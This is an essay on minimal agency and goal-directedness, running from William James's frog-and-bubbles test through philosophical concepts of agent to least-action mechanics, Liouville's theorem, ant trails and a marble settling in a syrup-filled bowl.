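# Minimal agency: from least-action physics to goal-directed control

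## What counts as an agent, and where the question comes from

An agent is a system that does things, rather than one that things merely happen to. Almost everyone agrees that a person planning a journey is an agent, and most people would say that a stone rolling down a hill is not. Philosophers, biologists and physicists disagree about the cases in between, such as a thermostat holding a room at a steady temperature or a bacterium swimming towards food. People who study minimal agency try to find the least a system must have to count as doing something. Some think that ordinary matter already has a faint form of agency.

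In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. With nothing in the way, both move in a straight line. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it indefinitely, although a short detour round its edge would bring them closer to the metal. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way past. James wrote that with the lover "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified ...", whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they arrive depends on accidents.

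Romeo obviously pursues a goal, so James's other comparison is more useful. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar of water held above them and stay there, although a small sideways movement would free them. A frog in the same position also swims straight up and hits the glass, but it then explores, goes back down and gets out under the rim. James concluded that pursuing future ends, and choosing means to them, is the mark of mind. Agency may well require less than mind, but we can test a system for it in the same way, by putting an obstacle in its way and seeing whether it still reaches the same end.

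The frog is goal-directed, and the bubbles seem not to be. A system is goal-directed if it tends to reach or keep a certain state from different starting points and despite disturbances. The filings partly meet this definition, because they reach the magnet from any side and only the card stops them. The frog does not fully meet it either, since a jar with no gap at the rim would stop it too. How goal-directed a system looks depends on which starting points and disturbances one tries.

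Simpler things than one might expect also pass the test. James described a headless frog with acid on its right knee. The frog wipes the acid off with its right foot, and if the experimenter amputates that foot, it often uses the left one. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often still escaped from under the glass. Some of James's contemporaries inferred that there was purpose in the spinal cord. James declined to say whether they were right, and cited them only to show that they all relied on the same test. If the observations are sound, a frog can change its means without anything much like human deliberation.

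### Degrees, a line and a zero

James called the boundary of the mental "certainly vague", but he also said that people attribute no mentality to sticks and stones. These remarks are compatible, but only if one separates three questions that people often conflate. Does agency come in degrees, so that a frog might have more of it than a bacterium? Is there a sharp line between agents and everything else? Does anything have no agency at all?

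A threshold is a point on the scale below which a system is not an agent, and it can be sharp or vague. A zero is a complete absence of agency. Money shows that a scale can have a zero without a sharp threshold, since a person can own nothing, yet no particular penny makes anyone rich. Temperature shows that a property can vary smoothly and still have a sharp threshold, since water at a given pressure freezes at a definite point. Every solid object has some length, though people call only a few of them long. So the claim that agency comes in degrees doesn't settle whether it has a sharp threshold or whether anything has none of it, and the conclusion that everything has a little needs a further premise.

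Writers on agency combine the answers differently. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023), the science writer Philip Ball suggests that agency may be a matter of degree, extending to the simplest living things but perhaps not to anything non-living. He cites the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, who argues that non-living particles that propel themselves lack true agency because they have no goals.

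Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, also treat agency as a matter of degree, but they measure it by structure. A system is more of an agent the more layers of nested control it contains and the deeper those layers go. They hold that goal-directedness comes from outside the entity, from larger structures they call fields, and they distinguish it from self-directedness. This seems to allow something to be strongly goal-directed but hardly an agent, which is one reason not to treat goal-directedness and agency as synonyms.

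Others look for a single property that all agents share. *Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) identifies it as the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if one took different actions. Davoody Beni means the definition to be inclusive, and it covers both natural and artificial systems. But it excludes any system without such models, however well that system corrects its course.

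At the other extreme, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a broad sense in which things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations, so that agency is virtually everywhere. *On Action and Integration* (2025) attributes a similar view of action to the philosopher John Hyman, who takes an action to be the causing of a change by a substance and adds a further condition only for human action. A fire burning a log would qualify, as would the sun burning someone's skin or vinegar curdling milk. Luca Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), uses the last two examples to argue that "making things happen" is too broad a definition.

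None of this involves goals. The claim that everything in physics, down to the electron, is minimally goal-directed is much stronger, and the fact that everything causes something doesn't support it.

### The trouble with starting from human intention

Philosophers have mostly tried to decide what counts as an agent by starting with the clearest case, a human being acting on purpose, and working down to simpler ones. Elisabeth Pacherie argues in *Agency* (Cambridge Elements, 2026) that this approach makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency.

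The dominant philosophical account of action comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who in the 1950s and 1960s explained action in general through intentional action. In the causal version that grew out of Davidson's work, a movement is an intentional action when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause it in the right way. Someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar has done both things, because the one event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". This account works tolerably well for people, but it doesn't distinguish a bacterium, which presumably has no beliefs, from a stone. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, so on his view even a cat stalking a bird lacks them.

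Defenders of the account can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that it describes one important kind of agency and that simpler kinds may exist alongside it. This reply is reasonable and removes the contradiction, but it leaves the simpler kinds undescribed, which was Pacherie's complaint.

A further difficulty arises with humans. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry lists several repairs. One requires the movement to be sensitive to conditions. A climber who meant to let go would open his hand differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, but the unnerved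 climber would not. Harry Frankfurt's version requires something to guide the movement while it is happening, not merely set it off.

This looks a lot like James's card and wall. If such repairs are right, intentional action needs continuing adjustment as well as a mental cause, and one can look for adjustment in systems that have no mind.

Ferrero also makes adjustment to obstacles part of pursuing a goal, but he worries that physical systems settling into equilibrium will seem to persist in the same way, and that one might want to exclude them. He leaves open whether the outward pattern of behaviour is enough or whether the system must somehow represent its goal internally. He also notes that an agent can exercise its agency by doing very little, such as rolling downhill or letting the wind fill a sail, as long as it monitors events and is ready to intervene. A skier and a loose ski might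 therefore take the same line down a slope, but they would respond differently if the slope changed.

### Four concepts of agent

Some of the disagreement about simple systems arises because people use different concepts of agent. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four.

Okasha's minimal concept of agency is doing something. He takes it from Fred Dretske's example of a captive rat, which may move its paw towards a lever to get food, or have its paw moved by a scientist. The immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat only in the first case. By this standard, cells that divide, hearts that beat and bacteria that swim are all agents, and so are many machines. A species is not, because extinction happens to it when its members die. The contrast between inside and outside is rough, though. A magnet moves iron filings but not sawdust, so the movement also depends on the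 filings' own properties, and Okasha grants that there is more to say about where the contrast lies.

In computer science, an intelligent agent is something that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. The simplest kind reacts only to what it senses at that moment. Thermostats qualify, as do nearly all organisms and many of their parts, such as the immune system.

In economics, by contrast, a rational agent is one whose choices are consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, called utility. If it prefers A to B and B to C, for example, it should prefer A to C. The agent need not calculate anything, and researchers have tested the choices of rats, pigeons and insects for this kind of consistency.

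Finally, philosophers describe an intentional agent, whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does. Okasha thinks most organisms are clearly not agents in this sense. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen does not do so because it believes the oxygen lies that way.

Writers disagree about what "minimal" means. Facal (2026), in the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, records that the philosopher Jeff Sebo uses "minimal agency" for goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. A beating heart is a minimal agent in Okasha's sense but quite possibly not in Sebo's, though the two may agree on all the facts about hearts.

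Okasha also separates two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some biologists and philosophers believe that organisms really have the attributes of agency, and that this sets them apart from other things. Others find it useful to treat an organism as if it were an agent when explaining how its behaviour evolved. Okasha thinks none of the four concepts is quite enough for the first group, because none captures the autonomy that seems to distinguish a whole organism from its immune system.

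DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, object to the stronger claim that the agency of organisms can't be explained by physiological mechanisms, development or natural selection. They find it unsound and unsupported by current biology. Their objection seems right, but one can accept it and still call organisms agents. Ball points out that atoms lack emotions as well as agency, yet few people conclude that emotions are unreal. Even if molecules fully explained why a bacterium swims, swimming would still be something the bacterium does.

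A more radical doubt is whether agency belongs to the system at all. Daniel Dennett proposed treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and seeing whether this predicts what it does. Ball illustrates the idea with a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from a tower. Newton's laws give the cannonball's whole path but are not much help with the pigeon. Assuming that the pigeon aims not to hit the ground at least lets us predict that it will not follow the cannonball down.

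Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, extends this to particular features such as memory, which he thinks observers attribute to a system because doing so compresses their predictions. The threshold for agency would then lie wherever talk of agents becomes useful, and it could move when someone found a better physical model. This may be true of the word "agent", but it is less convincing about what the word refers to, since the frog turns back from the glass whichever model anyone uses.

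### What more an agent might need

If merely doing something is too little and acting on reasons is too much, the interesting requirements lie between them. The main candidates are these:

- A preferred state: there is some condition that the system tends to reach or return to.
- Error correction: the system measures how far it is from a set point and acts to reduce the difference.
- Memory: a present internal state carries information about the past and changes what the system does next.
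- Context dependence: the system responds differently to the same stimulus according to its internal state or surroundings.
- Self-maintenance: the system's activity helps to keep that very system in existence, an idea that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues tie to their three-condition definition of agency.
- Uncertainty: one can read the system's internal states as representing a spread of possibilities.
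- Planning: the system compares what would follow from different acts before it performs one of them.

The list may not be a ladder on which each rung includes the ones below. A device could store its past without maintaining anything, and an organism might maintain itself without planning anything. Ferrero raises a deeper version of this worry by asking whether more complex agency only adds new powers to the simpler kind or also transforms the old ones. If it only adds powers, then Romeo at the wall is doing what the frog does under the jar, with extra abilities. If it transforms the old ones, their detours could look alike from outside and still be different kinds of act.

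## A thrown ball: does least action imply a goal?

A ball thrown straight up slows down, stops and falls back into the hand. Newton's laws explain this moment by moment, as gravity changes the ball's velocity. The least-action principle gives the same flight, but it starts from where and when the flight begins and ends, and picks out the path in between by a property of the whole path. Described this way, the ball sounds a bit like Romeo, who keeps the same goal and adapts his path to reach it. If the resemblance is real, goal-directedness extends down to basic physics, where the biologist Michael Levin puts the bottom of his scale.

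### The physical action of a throw

The property in question is the physical action, S, a number that mechanics assigns to a whole path. (It has nothing to do with action in the sense of doing something.) To find it, take the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each moment and add up the result over the flight:

$$S=\int_0^T\left(\tfrac12 m\dot y^2-mgy\right)dt$$

Here m is the ball's mass, y its height above the hand, ẏ its velocity, g the acceleration due to gravity and T the duration of the flight.

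Suppose a 1 kg ball returns to the hand after 2 seconds, with g = 9.8 m/s². It leaves the hand at 9.8 m/s and peaks at 4.9 m after 1 second. We can compare this flight with imaginary ones that start and end in the hand at the same times but have every height multiplied by the same factor.

| Factor | Peak height (m) | Kinetic part (J·s) | Potential part (J·s) | S (J·s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
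| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| 1 (the real flight) | 4.9 | 32 | 64 | −32 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 128 | 128 | 0 |

With a factor of 0 the ball hovers at the hand for two seconds, and with a factor of 2 it goes twice as high in the same time. Going higher lowers S because potential energy counts negatively, but it also requires more speed, and the kinetic part of S grows with the square of the factor. S is lowest at a factor of 1. The minus sign on S has no significance, since measuring heights from the ground instead of the hand would shift all four values by the same amount.

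Four flights prove nothing about all the others. To cover them all, add to the real path y(t) a deviation εη(t), where η is any shape that vanishes at the start and the end, and ε is a small number that sets its size. Substituting this into S and integrating once by parts gives

$$S(\varepsilon)=S(0)-\varepsilon\,m\int_0^T(\ddot y+g)\,\eta\,dt+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,m\int_0^T\dot\eta^2\,dt$$

The principle requires S to be stationary, which means that a tiny deviation produces no change in S proportional to the deviation's size. The middle term must therefore vanish for every shape η. If ÿ + g were positive during some part of the flight, one could choose a deviation confined to that part for which the term would not vanish. So ÿ = −g at every moment, which is Newton's law for a falling body. Conversely, if ÿ = −g throughout, the middle term vanishes for every deviation.

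The last term is never negative, so every departure from the real flight raises S. For the ball, then, S really is least. (In the table, each flight's S exceeds the real one by 32 times the square of its factor's distance from 1.)

The two laws determine the same motion from different information. Newton's law uses the ball's height and velocity at launch, while the least-action principle uses its height at launch and at the end, with the times. In the example, "leaves at 9.8 m/s" and "is back in the hand after 2 seconds" specify the same motion. *When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) treats the general case of a particle moving along a line under any potential energy. It adds that a path obeys the law of motion if and only if every sufficiently short piece of it has the least S among nearby alternatives.

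### The case for a purpose

This way of explaining motion began in optics. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light travels between two points along the path that takes the least time. Light moves more slowly in water than in air, so the quickest path from a lamp to a point under water goes further through the air and less far through the water than a straight line would. As the point where the ray crosses the surface moves away from the lamp, the time in air grows at the rate sin α/v₁ and the time in water shrinks at the rate sin β/v₂, where α and β are the ray's angles to the vertical in air and water, and v₁ and v₂ are its speeds there. At the quickest crossing point these rates are equal, so sin α/sin β = v₁/v₂, which is Snell's law of refraction.

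Glick recounts in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics* that Leibniz thought this derivation much better than Descartes's, which compared light to colliding balls. Leibniz suspected that Descartes would never have reached the law that way if he hadn't already heard of Snell's discovery. It seemed that one could discover the law by reasoning from ends, but only reproduce it by reasoning from pushes.

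Pierre-Louis Maupertuis applied this idea to mechanics in 1744. His quantity differed slightly from the modern S. He called his principle "so wise, so worthy of the Supreme Being". According to Meer (2022), he later replaced forces with a final cause, an end for the sake of which things happen, and defended the result as a new teleology. Max Planck later wrote that photons "behave like intelligent beings" because they always select the quickest route. Science-Education-Research's *photons select the path which will take them most quickly* cites this passage as an example of figurative language in science.

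The case for a goal rests on physics as well as on piety and figures of speech. *The Principle of Least Action as the Logical Empiricist's Shibboleth* (Stöltzner, 2002) describes how interest in the principle revived in the decades around 1900 because it unified mechanics, electrodynamics, thermodynamics and relativity. Planck ranked it highest among physical laws, on the grounds that it had survived relativity when so many others had not. The principle also seems to explain where a ball goes now partly by where the ball will be later.

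Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who put the principle at the centre of mechanics in 1788, saw it as a simple and general result of the laws of mechanics, with no metaphysics in it. The derivation above is consistent with his view, but it also works in reverse, so by itself it doesn't settle which law explains the other. Glick suggests that the least-action principle is a constraint, like the conservation of energy. It limits what the laws of motion could be, and would probably have held even if those laws had been somewhat different. This seems to be the best way of treating the principle as more than a calculating device, and it doesn't require the ball to have a goal, just as the conservation of energy doesn't.

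Richard Feynman asked whether light smells the nearby paths and checks them against each other to find the right one. The same question arises for a ball, and his formulation of quantum mechanics partly answers it. Every path from A to B contributes a complex number whose phase is S/ħ, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10⁻³⁴ J·s. If the ball's flight goes 1% too high, S is larger by only 0.003 J·s, but this turns the phase by about 3 × 10³¹ radians. Contributions from flights like this cancel almost perfectly, and only those from paths extremely close to the stationary path add up.

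The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem concludes that this completely defeats the teleological reading. Glick doubts it, because the "paths" run through an abstract space of configurations, so their interference isn't a mechanical process like that of ripples on a pond, and Feynman himself seems to have regarded them as a device for making predictions. Glick is right that this leaves the principle without a familiar kind of mechanism. But that doesn't support the teleological reading either, because the formalism assigns a probability to every possible endpoint by the same rule and treats none of them as a destination.

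### Does the explanation lie in the ball?

If the least-action principle explains the ball's path, what does the ball itself contribute? Philosophers have debated a version of this question without invoking goals. Dispositionalists hold that the ultimate explanation of every change lies in the dispositions of things, such as salt's disposition to dissolve in water. In *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action*, Katzav (2004) argues that this view is incompatible with the principle, and he explicitly sets final causes aside.

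Katzav has two main arguments. The first is that the principle of least action compares the action of a particle's actual path with that of other paths it might have taken from the same starting conditions. But if a particle's dispositions are essential to it, those conditions leave only one possible path, so there is nothing to compare. He also argues that the principle explains why the equations of motion hold, and hence why things have the dispositions they do, which would mean the dispositions are not ultimate.

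Ellis (2005), in *Katzav on the limitations of dispositionalism*, replies that being "Lagrangian" is an essential property of every physical system. Smart and Thébault (2015), in *Dispositions and the principle of least action revisited*, find this somewhat ad hoc because it leaves unexplained why that property should be essential. They prefer Alexander Bird's answer that the alternative paths only have to be logically possible, meaning that one can describe them without contradiction. The table above supports Bird, since anyone can calculate S for a ball that hovers at the hand for two seconds without supposing that a real ball could do it.

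Smart and Thébault answer the second argument by pointing out that one can derive the principle from the equations of motion, as well as the equations from the principle. Katzav had noted that physicists usually start from the principle, but this habit doesn't show which explains the other, and it isn't universal. David Hilbert derived the equations of general relativity largely from an action principle, whereas Einstein found them by different reasoning. Smart and Thébault don't claim that their case is conclusive. *Dispositions and the Least Action Principle* (2022) defends dispositions in another way, by treating the principle as part of the framework of classical physics and the dispositions as the charges through which things interact.

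Neither view gives much reason to think the ball has a goal. If Katzav is right, part of the explanation lies in a law about whole paths, which isn't a property of the ball. If the dispositionalists are right, the ball contributes a tendency to accelerate downwards at each moment, which can be described without mentioning the hand.

### Physical action that is not least

Many systems that obey the principle don't keep S as small as possible, which would at least be a recognisable goal. Gray and Taylor's main example is the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bobbing on an ideal spring. Its S is least only over times shorter than half a period.

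To see why, take the weight's real motion over a time T and add a deviation in the shape of a single smooth bump of height a, half of a sine wave. S changes by

$$\frac{m a^2T}{4}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{T}\right)^2-\omega^2\right]$$

where ω is 2π divided by the period. The first term in the brackets comes from the extra kinetic energy, and it shrinks as the bump spreads over a longer time. The second comes from the potential energy stored in the spring and doesn't shrink. They are equal when T is exactly half a period, and beyond that the bump lowers S. Faster wiggles still raise it. S therefore has a saddle point at the real motion, like the top of a mountain pass, which is the lowest point along the ridge and the highest point along the road. *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* (2021) gives an elementary proof that half a period is the exact limit.

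The real motion never has the greatest S, because one can always add tiny, rapid wiggles to the path that increase the kinetic energy and barely change the potential energy. Lagrange and Glick both wrote that a maximum was possible, though Glick's argument works equally well with a saddle point. If the real motion doesn't always minimise S, Maupertuis loses his basis for calling nature thrifty. *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (Veldman, 2023) argues more generally that the old teleology of least action was abandoned because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics, not because of philosophical argument or experiment.

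Someone who thinks least action implies a goal has two good replies. For a ball in uniform gravity, the actual path has the least S however long the flight lasts, so the objection doesn't apply to the thrown ball. Even for the spring, every short enough piece of the motion has the least S, so one can still say that nature economizes on S over short intervals.

The replies justify the word "least", but they give little support to the idea of a goal. Gray and Taylor borrow a comparison with the shortest routes on a sphere, which run along great circles. An aircraft that flies three-quarters of the way round the Earth on a great circle takes the shortest route between any two nearby points on its journey. But its whole route is far from the shortest, and a pilot who cared about the destination would have gone the other way. Minimizing over short stretches is what one would expect from something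 that follows a local rule and isn't aiming for a destination.

### Who supplies the endpoint?

In the worked example, whoever posed the problem, not the ball, set the condition that the ball be back in the hand after 2 seconds. Glick makes the same point about light. Explanations of this type take both ends of the path as given and explain only the shape of the path between them.

One can check this by disturbing the ball. If someone taps it sideways at 3 m/s at the top of its flight, it still takes 1 second to fall to the height of the hand, but it arrives 3 metres away. Its later motion does not compensate for the tap, whereas James's frog turned back from the glass and tried somewhere else. The tapped ball still obeys the least-action principle, because S is stationary for its path from the tap to the new landing place. To apply the principle, one uses that landing place as the endpoint.

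So the hand can't be the goal. The ball's goal might still be to make S stationary, wherever it lands. Glick grants that someone might call this teleology, though of an unfamiliar kind, since the goal is a feature of the ball's whole history rather than a later state. The tap doesn't rule this out, because the tapped ball also makes S stationary. No other disturbance would rule it out either. If the bat exerts a force during the flight, one can include the bat in the system and calculate S for both together.

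When we call a system goal-directed, we distinguish disturbances it can cope with from those that would defeat it, as a sealed jar would defeat the frog. Within classical mechanics, nothing anyone could do to the ball would count as defeating it. We could still call least action the ball's goal, but the word would no longer distinguish goal-directed systems from others, and it wouldn't help predict where a tapped ball will go.

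### Why frictionless motion never settles

The definition of goal-directedness also requires convergence, meaning that different starting points lead to the same state. An attractor is a state or set of states to which a system returns from a range of nearby states, and mechanics without friction has no attractors.

The reason is Liouville's theorem. Physicists plot a ball's state as a point in phase space, a chart with height on one axis and momentum on the other. A batch of balls with slightly different heights and momenta fills a small patch of this chart. According to the theorem, frictionless motion can shift, stretch and bend the patch but never changes its area (or its volume, for systems that need more coordinates).

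A batch of 1 kg balls is in flight, with heights within 10 cm of one another and velocities within 0.1 m/s. After one second, gravity has reduced each ball's upward velocity by 9.8 m/s, so their velocities still span 0.1 m/s. The fastest balls have gained 10 cm on the slowest, so the batch's heights now span 20 cm. The rectangle on the chart has become a slanted parallelogram with the same area.

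For the general proof, write H for the total energy as a function of height y and momentum p. Frictionless motion obeys ẏ = ∂H/∂p and ṗ = −∂H/∂y. The rate at which a small patch expands, relative to its area, is

$$\frac{\partial\dot y}{\partial y}+\frac{\partial\dot p}{\partial p}=\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial y\,\partial p}-\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial p\,\partial y}=0$$

There can't be an attractor, because the patch of states around it would have to shrink, and no patch ever does.

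Springs come closest to an exception. Suppose several weights on identical springs start from the same place at the same moment with different velocities. They take different paths, but half a period later they are all in one place again. Although this resembles a fixed end reached by variable means, the weights arrive with velocities that differ as much as they did at the start, so they immediately separate again. A spring also doesn't correct disturbances. If a push makes it swing more widely, the swing stays wider permanently.

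The obvious reply is that real balls do settle. A ball falling through air approaches a steady speed whatever speed it started with, and a ball dropped on the floor eventually stops bouncing. Friction makes this possible, and the least-action principle in the form given above leaves friction out. (Physicists also define an "action" for noisy systems that do settle, but that is a different quantity from S.)

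Friction comes from interactions between molecules, so we can treat the ball, the air and the floor together as one frictionless system, to which Liouville's theorem applies. A set of possible states of this system keeps the same volume in the full phase space, while its spread in the ball's height and speed shrinks and its spread in the molecules' motions grows. So part of a frictionless system, such as the ball, can have an attractor even though the whole system cannot.

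This must be right, or Liouville's theorem would show that people have no goals either, since they too consist of molecules. The theorem allows goal-directed systems in a world that obeys the least-action principle, but it shows that the principle alone is not enough to produce one. The system also needs surroundings into which it can lose the differences between its starting points, and the ball in the worked example had none.

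### Light, lifeguards and ants

Feynman compared the refracted ray to a lifeguard who has to reach a swimmer. Running is faster than swimming, so she should run some way along the beach before entering the water, just as light goes further through the air. Ants do something similar when they cross two surfaces. If all three take roughly the quickest route, one might think they differ only in complexity.

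In *Fermat's Principle of Least Time Predicts Refraction of Ant Trails*, Oettler, Schmid and colleagues (2013) tested whether ant trails follow the path of least time. They used three colonies of the little fire ant, each with several thousand workers, and connected each nest by a bridge to one corner of an arena with food in the opposite corner. Different materials covered the two halves of the floor. The ants averaged 4.89 mm/s on smooth plastic ("glass" in the paper), 2.97 mm/s on smooth felt and 1.73 mm/s on rough felt. The researchers tested each colony with every combination of three surface pairs and two food positions, which made 18 week-long trials. They kept the room dark so that the ants couldn't find the food by sight. They filmed ants on the finished trails to measure their speeds, calculated the least-time crossing angle for each trial, and compared it with the angle of the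 trail over the last three days.

In 17 of the 18 trials, the trail deviated from the straight line in the direction that saves time, a result that would occur by chance about once in 10,000 experiments. The trails did not differ significantly from the least-time prediction, with 12 on one side of it and 6 on the other. This gives the prediction only limited support, because 18 trials can't detect a small bias and a 12-to-6 split is compatible with a tendency to bend too little. Still, the angle was closer to the least-time angle than to the straight line in 15 trials, and the estimated travel time was closer to the optimum in 13.

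The trail ran nearly straight in five of the six control trials with plastic on both sides, which is evidence against the idea that the ants simply prefer certain angles. The border between the surfaces is a bigger concern. In most test trials the ants followed it for some distance, perhaps because it helped them find their way, so saving time was probably not the only influence on the trail.

The three cases arise in very different ways. Christiaan Huygens's wave theory explains the bending of light by treating every point on an advancing wave as the source of a new small wave. The side of the wave that enters the water first slows down first, which turns the wave. No step depends on where the light will end up. The lifeguard can see the swimmer and compare routes before she sets off. For the ants, Oettler and colleagues suggest a process in which no ant has to compare routes. Workers lay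 down a pheromone that evaporates. The first trail is largely random, but ants on quicker variants complete more trips and lay more pheromone on them, so the trail gradually shifts towards the quickest route. This is plausible, and *Trails of ants converge or diverge through lens-shaped impediments* describes the same kind of reinforcement without central control. However, Oettler and colleagues did not observe how the trails first formed.

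If someone slides a slanted block of glass into the path of a ray after it has left the lamp, the ray bends at the glass surfaces and misses the point it would have reached. An observer at that point may well still see the lamp, because the lamp shines in all directions and a different ray can arrive along the new least-time path. This can make it look as if the original ray had adjusted to the glass.

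If the lifeguard is halfway down the beach when she notices a sandbank she could run along, she changes course and still reaches the same swimmer. The way she is organised, rather than the way someone described the problem, keeps her destination fixed when her route changes. Her first route might be slower than light's equivalent if she misjudges the angle, but she would be no less goal-directed.

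The ants probably belong with the lifeguard, though on a much slower timescale. If the surfaces changed, the old trail would fade wherever it had become slow, and reinforcement should gradually favour a new trail to the same food. But this might not happen if the old trail were so strong that too few ants left it. Oettler and colleagues never changed the surfaces during a trial, so their experiment did not test this. Swapping the two felts halfway through the week and photographing the trail each morning would be a simple test.

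## A marble in a bowl: following a gradient

A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth and eventually stops at the bottom. If someone flicks it up the side, it returns to the bottom. The thrown ball didn't return to its old path after a tap, because mechanics without friction has no attractors. Losing energy as heat to the bowl and the air is enough to give the marble an attractor at the bottom.

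### What friction does

The mathematics is simplest when friction is very strong, so imagine that the bowl is full of syrup. Let x be the marble's distance from the lowest point, positive on one side and negative on the other, and U(x) its potential energy there. Two forces act on it: the downhill pull, −U′(x), and a drag proportional to its velocity. In thick syrup these come into balance almost at once, so the acceleration drops out of Newton's law. In units that make the drag coefficient 1, what remains is

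$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-U'(x)$$

At each moment the marble moves in the direction that lowers U, and it moves faster where the slope is steeper. This is gradient following in its pure form. (A marble in a dry bowl only approximates it, since it runs some way up the far side before turning back.) The potential energy then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=U'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}=-U'(x)^2$$

A square can't be negative, so U falls wherever there is a slope. In a bowl with a single low point, the marble can only end up there.

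For a bowl with U = x²/2, the solution is x(t) = x(0)e⁻ᵗ. Marbles that start at x = −1 and x = 2 are 3 units apart, but after 5 units of time they are 0.02 apart and close to the bottom. If someone then pushes one of them out to x = 1, it returns to within 0.007 of the bottom after another 5 units of time.

The marble therefore meets the definition of goal-directedness, within limits. Its motion depends only on the slope at its current position, so a small ridge would keep it from the bottom, just as James's card kept the iron filings from the magnet.

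### The cost of a climb

The syrup's molecules constantly jostle the marble at random, sometimes pushing it uphill. Suppose that over a short time Δt these kicks add a displacement with mean zero and variance 2DΔt, where D is the strength of the noise. The marble's total displacement Δx then follows a bell curve centred on −U′Δt, with probability proportional to exp[−(Δx + U′Δt)²/4DΔt].

To find the relative probability of a whole path, multiply the factors for all its steps. The exponents add up, and as the steps get shorter the weight of a path approaches e⁻ᴶ, where

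$$J=\int_0^T\frac{1}{4D}\left(\frac{dx}{dt}+U'(x)\right)^2dt$$

Physicists call J the Onsager–Machlup cost, after Lars Onsager and Stefan Machlup. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell built a general theory of weakly noisy systems on it. (The exact formula has a further term for the bowl's curvature, which matters less as the noise gets weaker.)

Descent costs nothing, because dx/dt = −U′ makes the bracket zero. For a climb, one can rewrite the square:

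$$\left(\frac{dx}{dt}+U'\right)^2=\left(\frac{dx}{dt}-U'\right)^2+4U'\frac{dx}{dt}$$

Since U′dx/dt is the rate at which U rises, the last term contributes ΔU/D to the action, whatever route and timing the marble takes. The other term is never negative, and it is zero when dx/dt = U′. So the climb with the least action is the descent run backwards, and its action is ΔU/D.

With U = x²/2 and D = 0.1, climbing from the bottom to x = 1 raises U by 0.5. For a very slow climb, the action approaches 5 and the weight approaches e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The action is at least 5.1 if the climb takes 2 units of time, and at least 5.8 if it takes 1 unit. In the long run, the marble is also about 0.7% as likely to be in a narrow strip around x = 1 as in an equally narrow strip around the bottom.

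Halving the noise strength doubles the cost to 10 and lowers the weight to about 0.005%. When the noise is thermal, the cost equals the energy of the climb divided by kT, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. For a 5-gram marble climbing one millimetre at room temperature, the cost is roughly 10¹⁶, so in practice thermal noise drives only microscopic beads uphill.

ΔU/D thus measures how firmly an attractor holds. It depends on the surroundings as well as the marble and the bowl. The same bead in the same bowl will wander further from the bottom in a warm liquid than in a cool one.

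### Descent as a least-action path

Like the physical action S, J assigns a single number to a whole path. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the marble follows the gradient throughout. So among all paths with a given starting point and duration, the noiseless descent has the least J, and in this sense it is a least-action path.

J is always at its minimum here, whereas S is sometimes only stationary. Only the start has to be given, because minimizing J yields both the path and its endpoint.

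J resembles S more closely if both ends of the path are fixed. Multiplying out the bracket in J gives (dx/dt)²/4D + U′²/4D, plus a term that depends only on the endpoints. The first two terms have the form of kinetic minus potential energy for an imaginary frictionless particle with mass 1/2D and potential energy −U′²/4D. The noisy marble's paths that minimize J, including uphill ones, are the paths this particle would take.

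We can write a cost like J for any rule of motion, so a zero-cost path doesn't show that the marble's goal is to keep J low. For example, a marble in syrup on top of an upturned bowl obeys dx/dt = x. If we replace the bracket in J with (dx/dt − x), this marble's path also has zero cost, even though the marble moves away from the top and settles nowhere. J measures how far a path departs from what the system would do without noise. The first marble's attractor comes from friction and the shape of the bowl.

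### Theories that include the marble

Several theories define goal-directedness by the kind of behaviour that friction gives the marble. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Gerd Sommerhoff wanted an account that would apply equally to people, to organisms without intentions and to inanimate systems. The philosopher Ernest Nagel approved of this aim and built on Sommerhoff's work. On Nagel's account, a goal-directed system is plastic, meaning that it reaches its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning that it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His standard example is mammalian blood, which stays at about 90% water. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the concentration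 recovers.

Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble passes both tests. In syrup the two tests are equivalent, because the marble's next movement depends only on where it is, so a push just gives it a new starting point. The tests can give different results for a system with a memory. For example, someone who can find the station from anywhere in town but gives up after the third closed road is plastic but not very persistent.

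Bedau also lists a frictionless pendulum among the systems that pass, but this seems to be a mistake, since the pendulum, like the ideal spring, never undoes a push.

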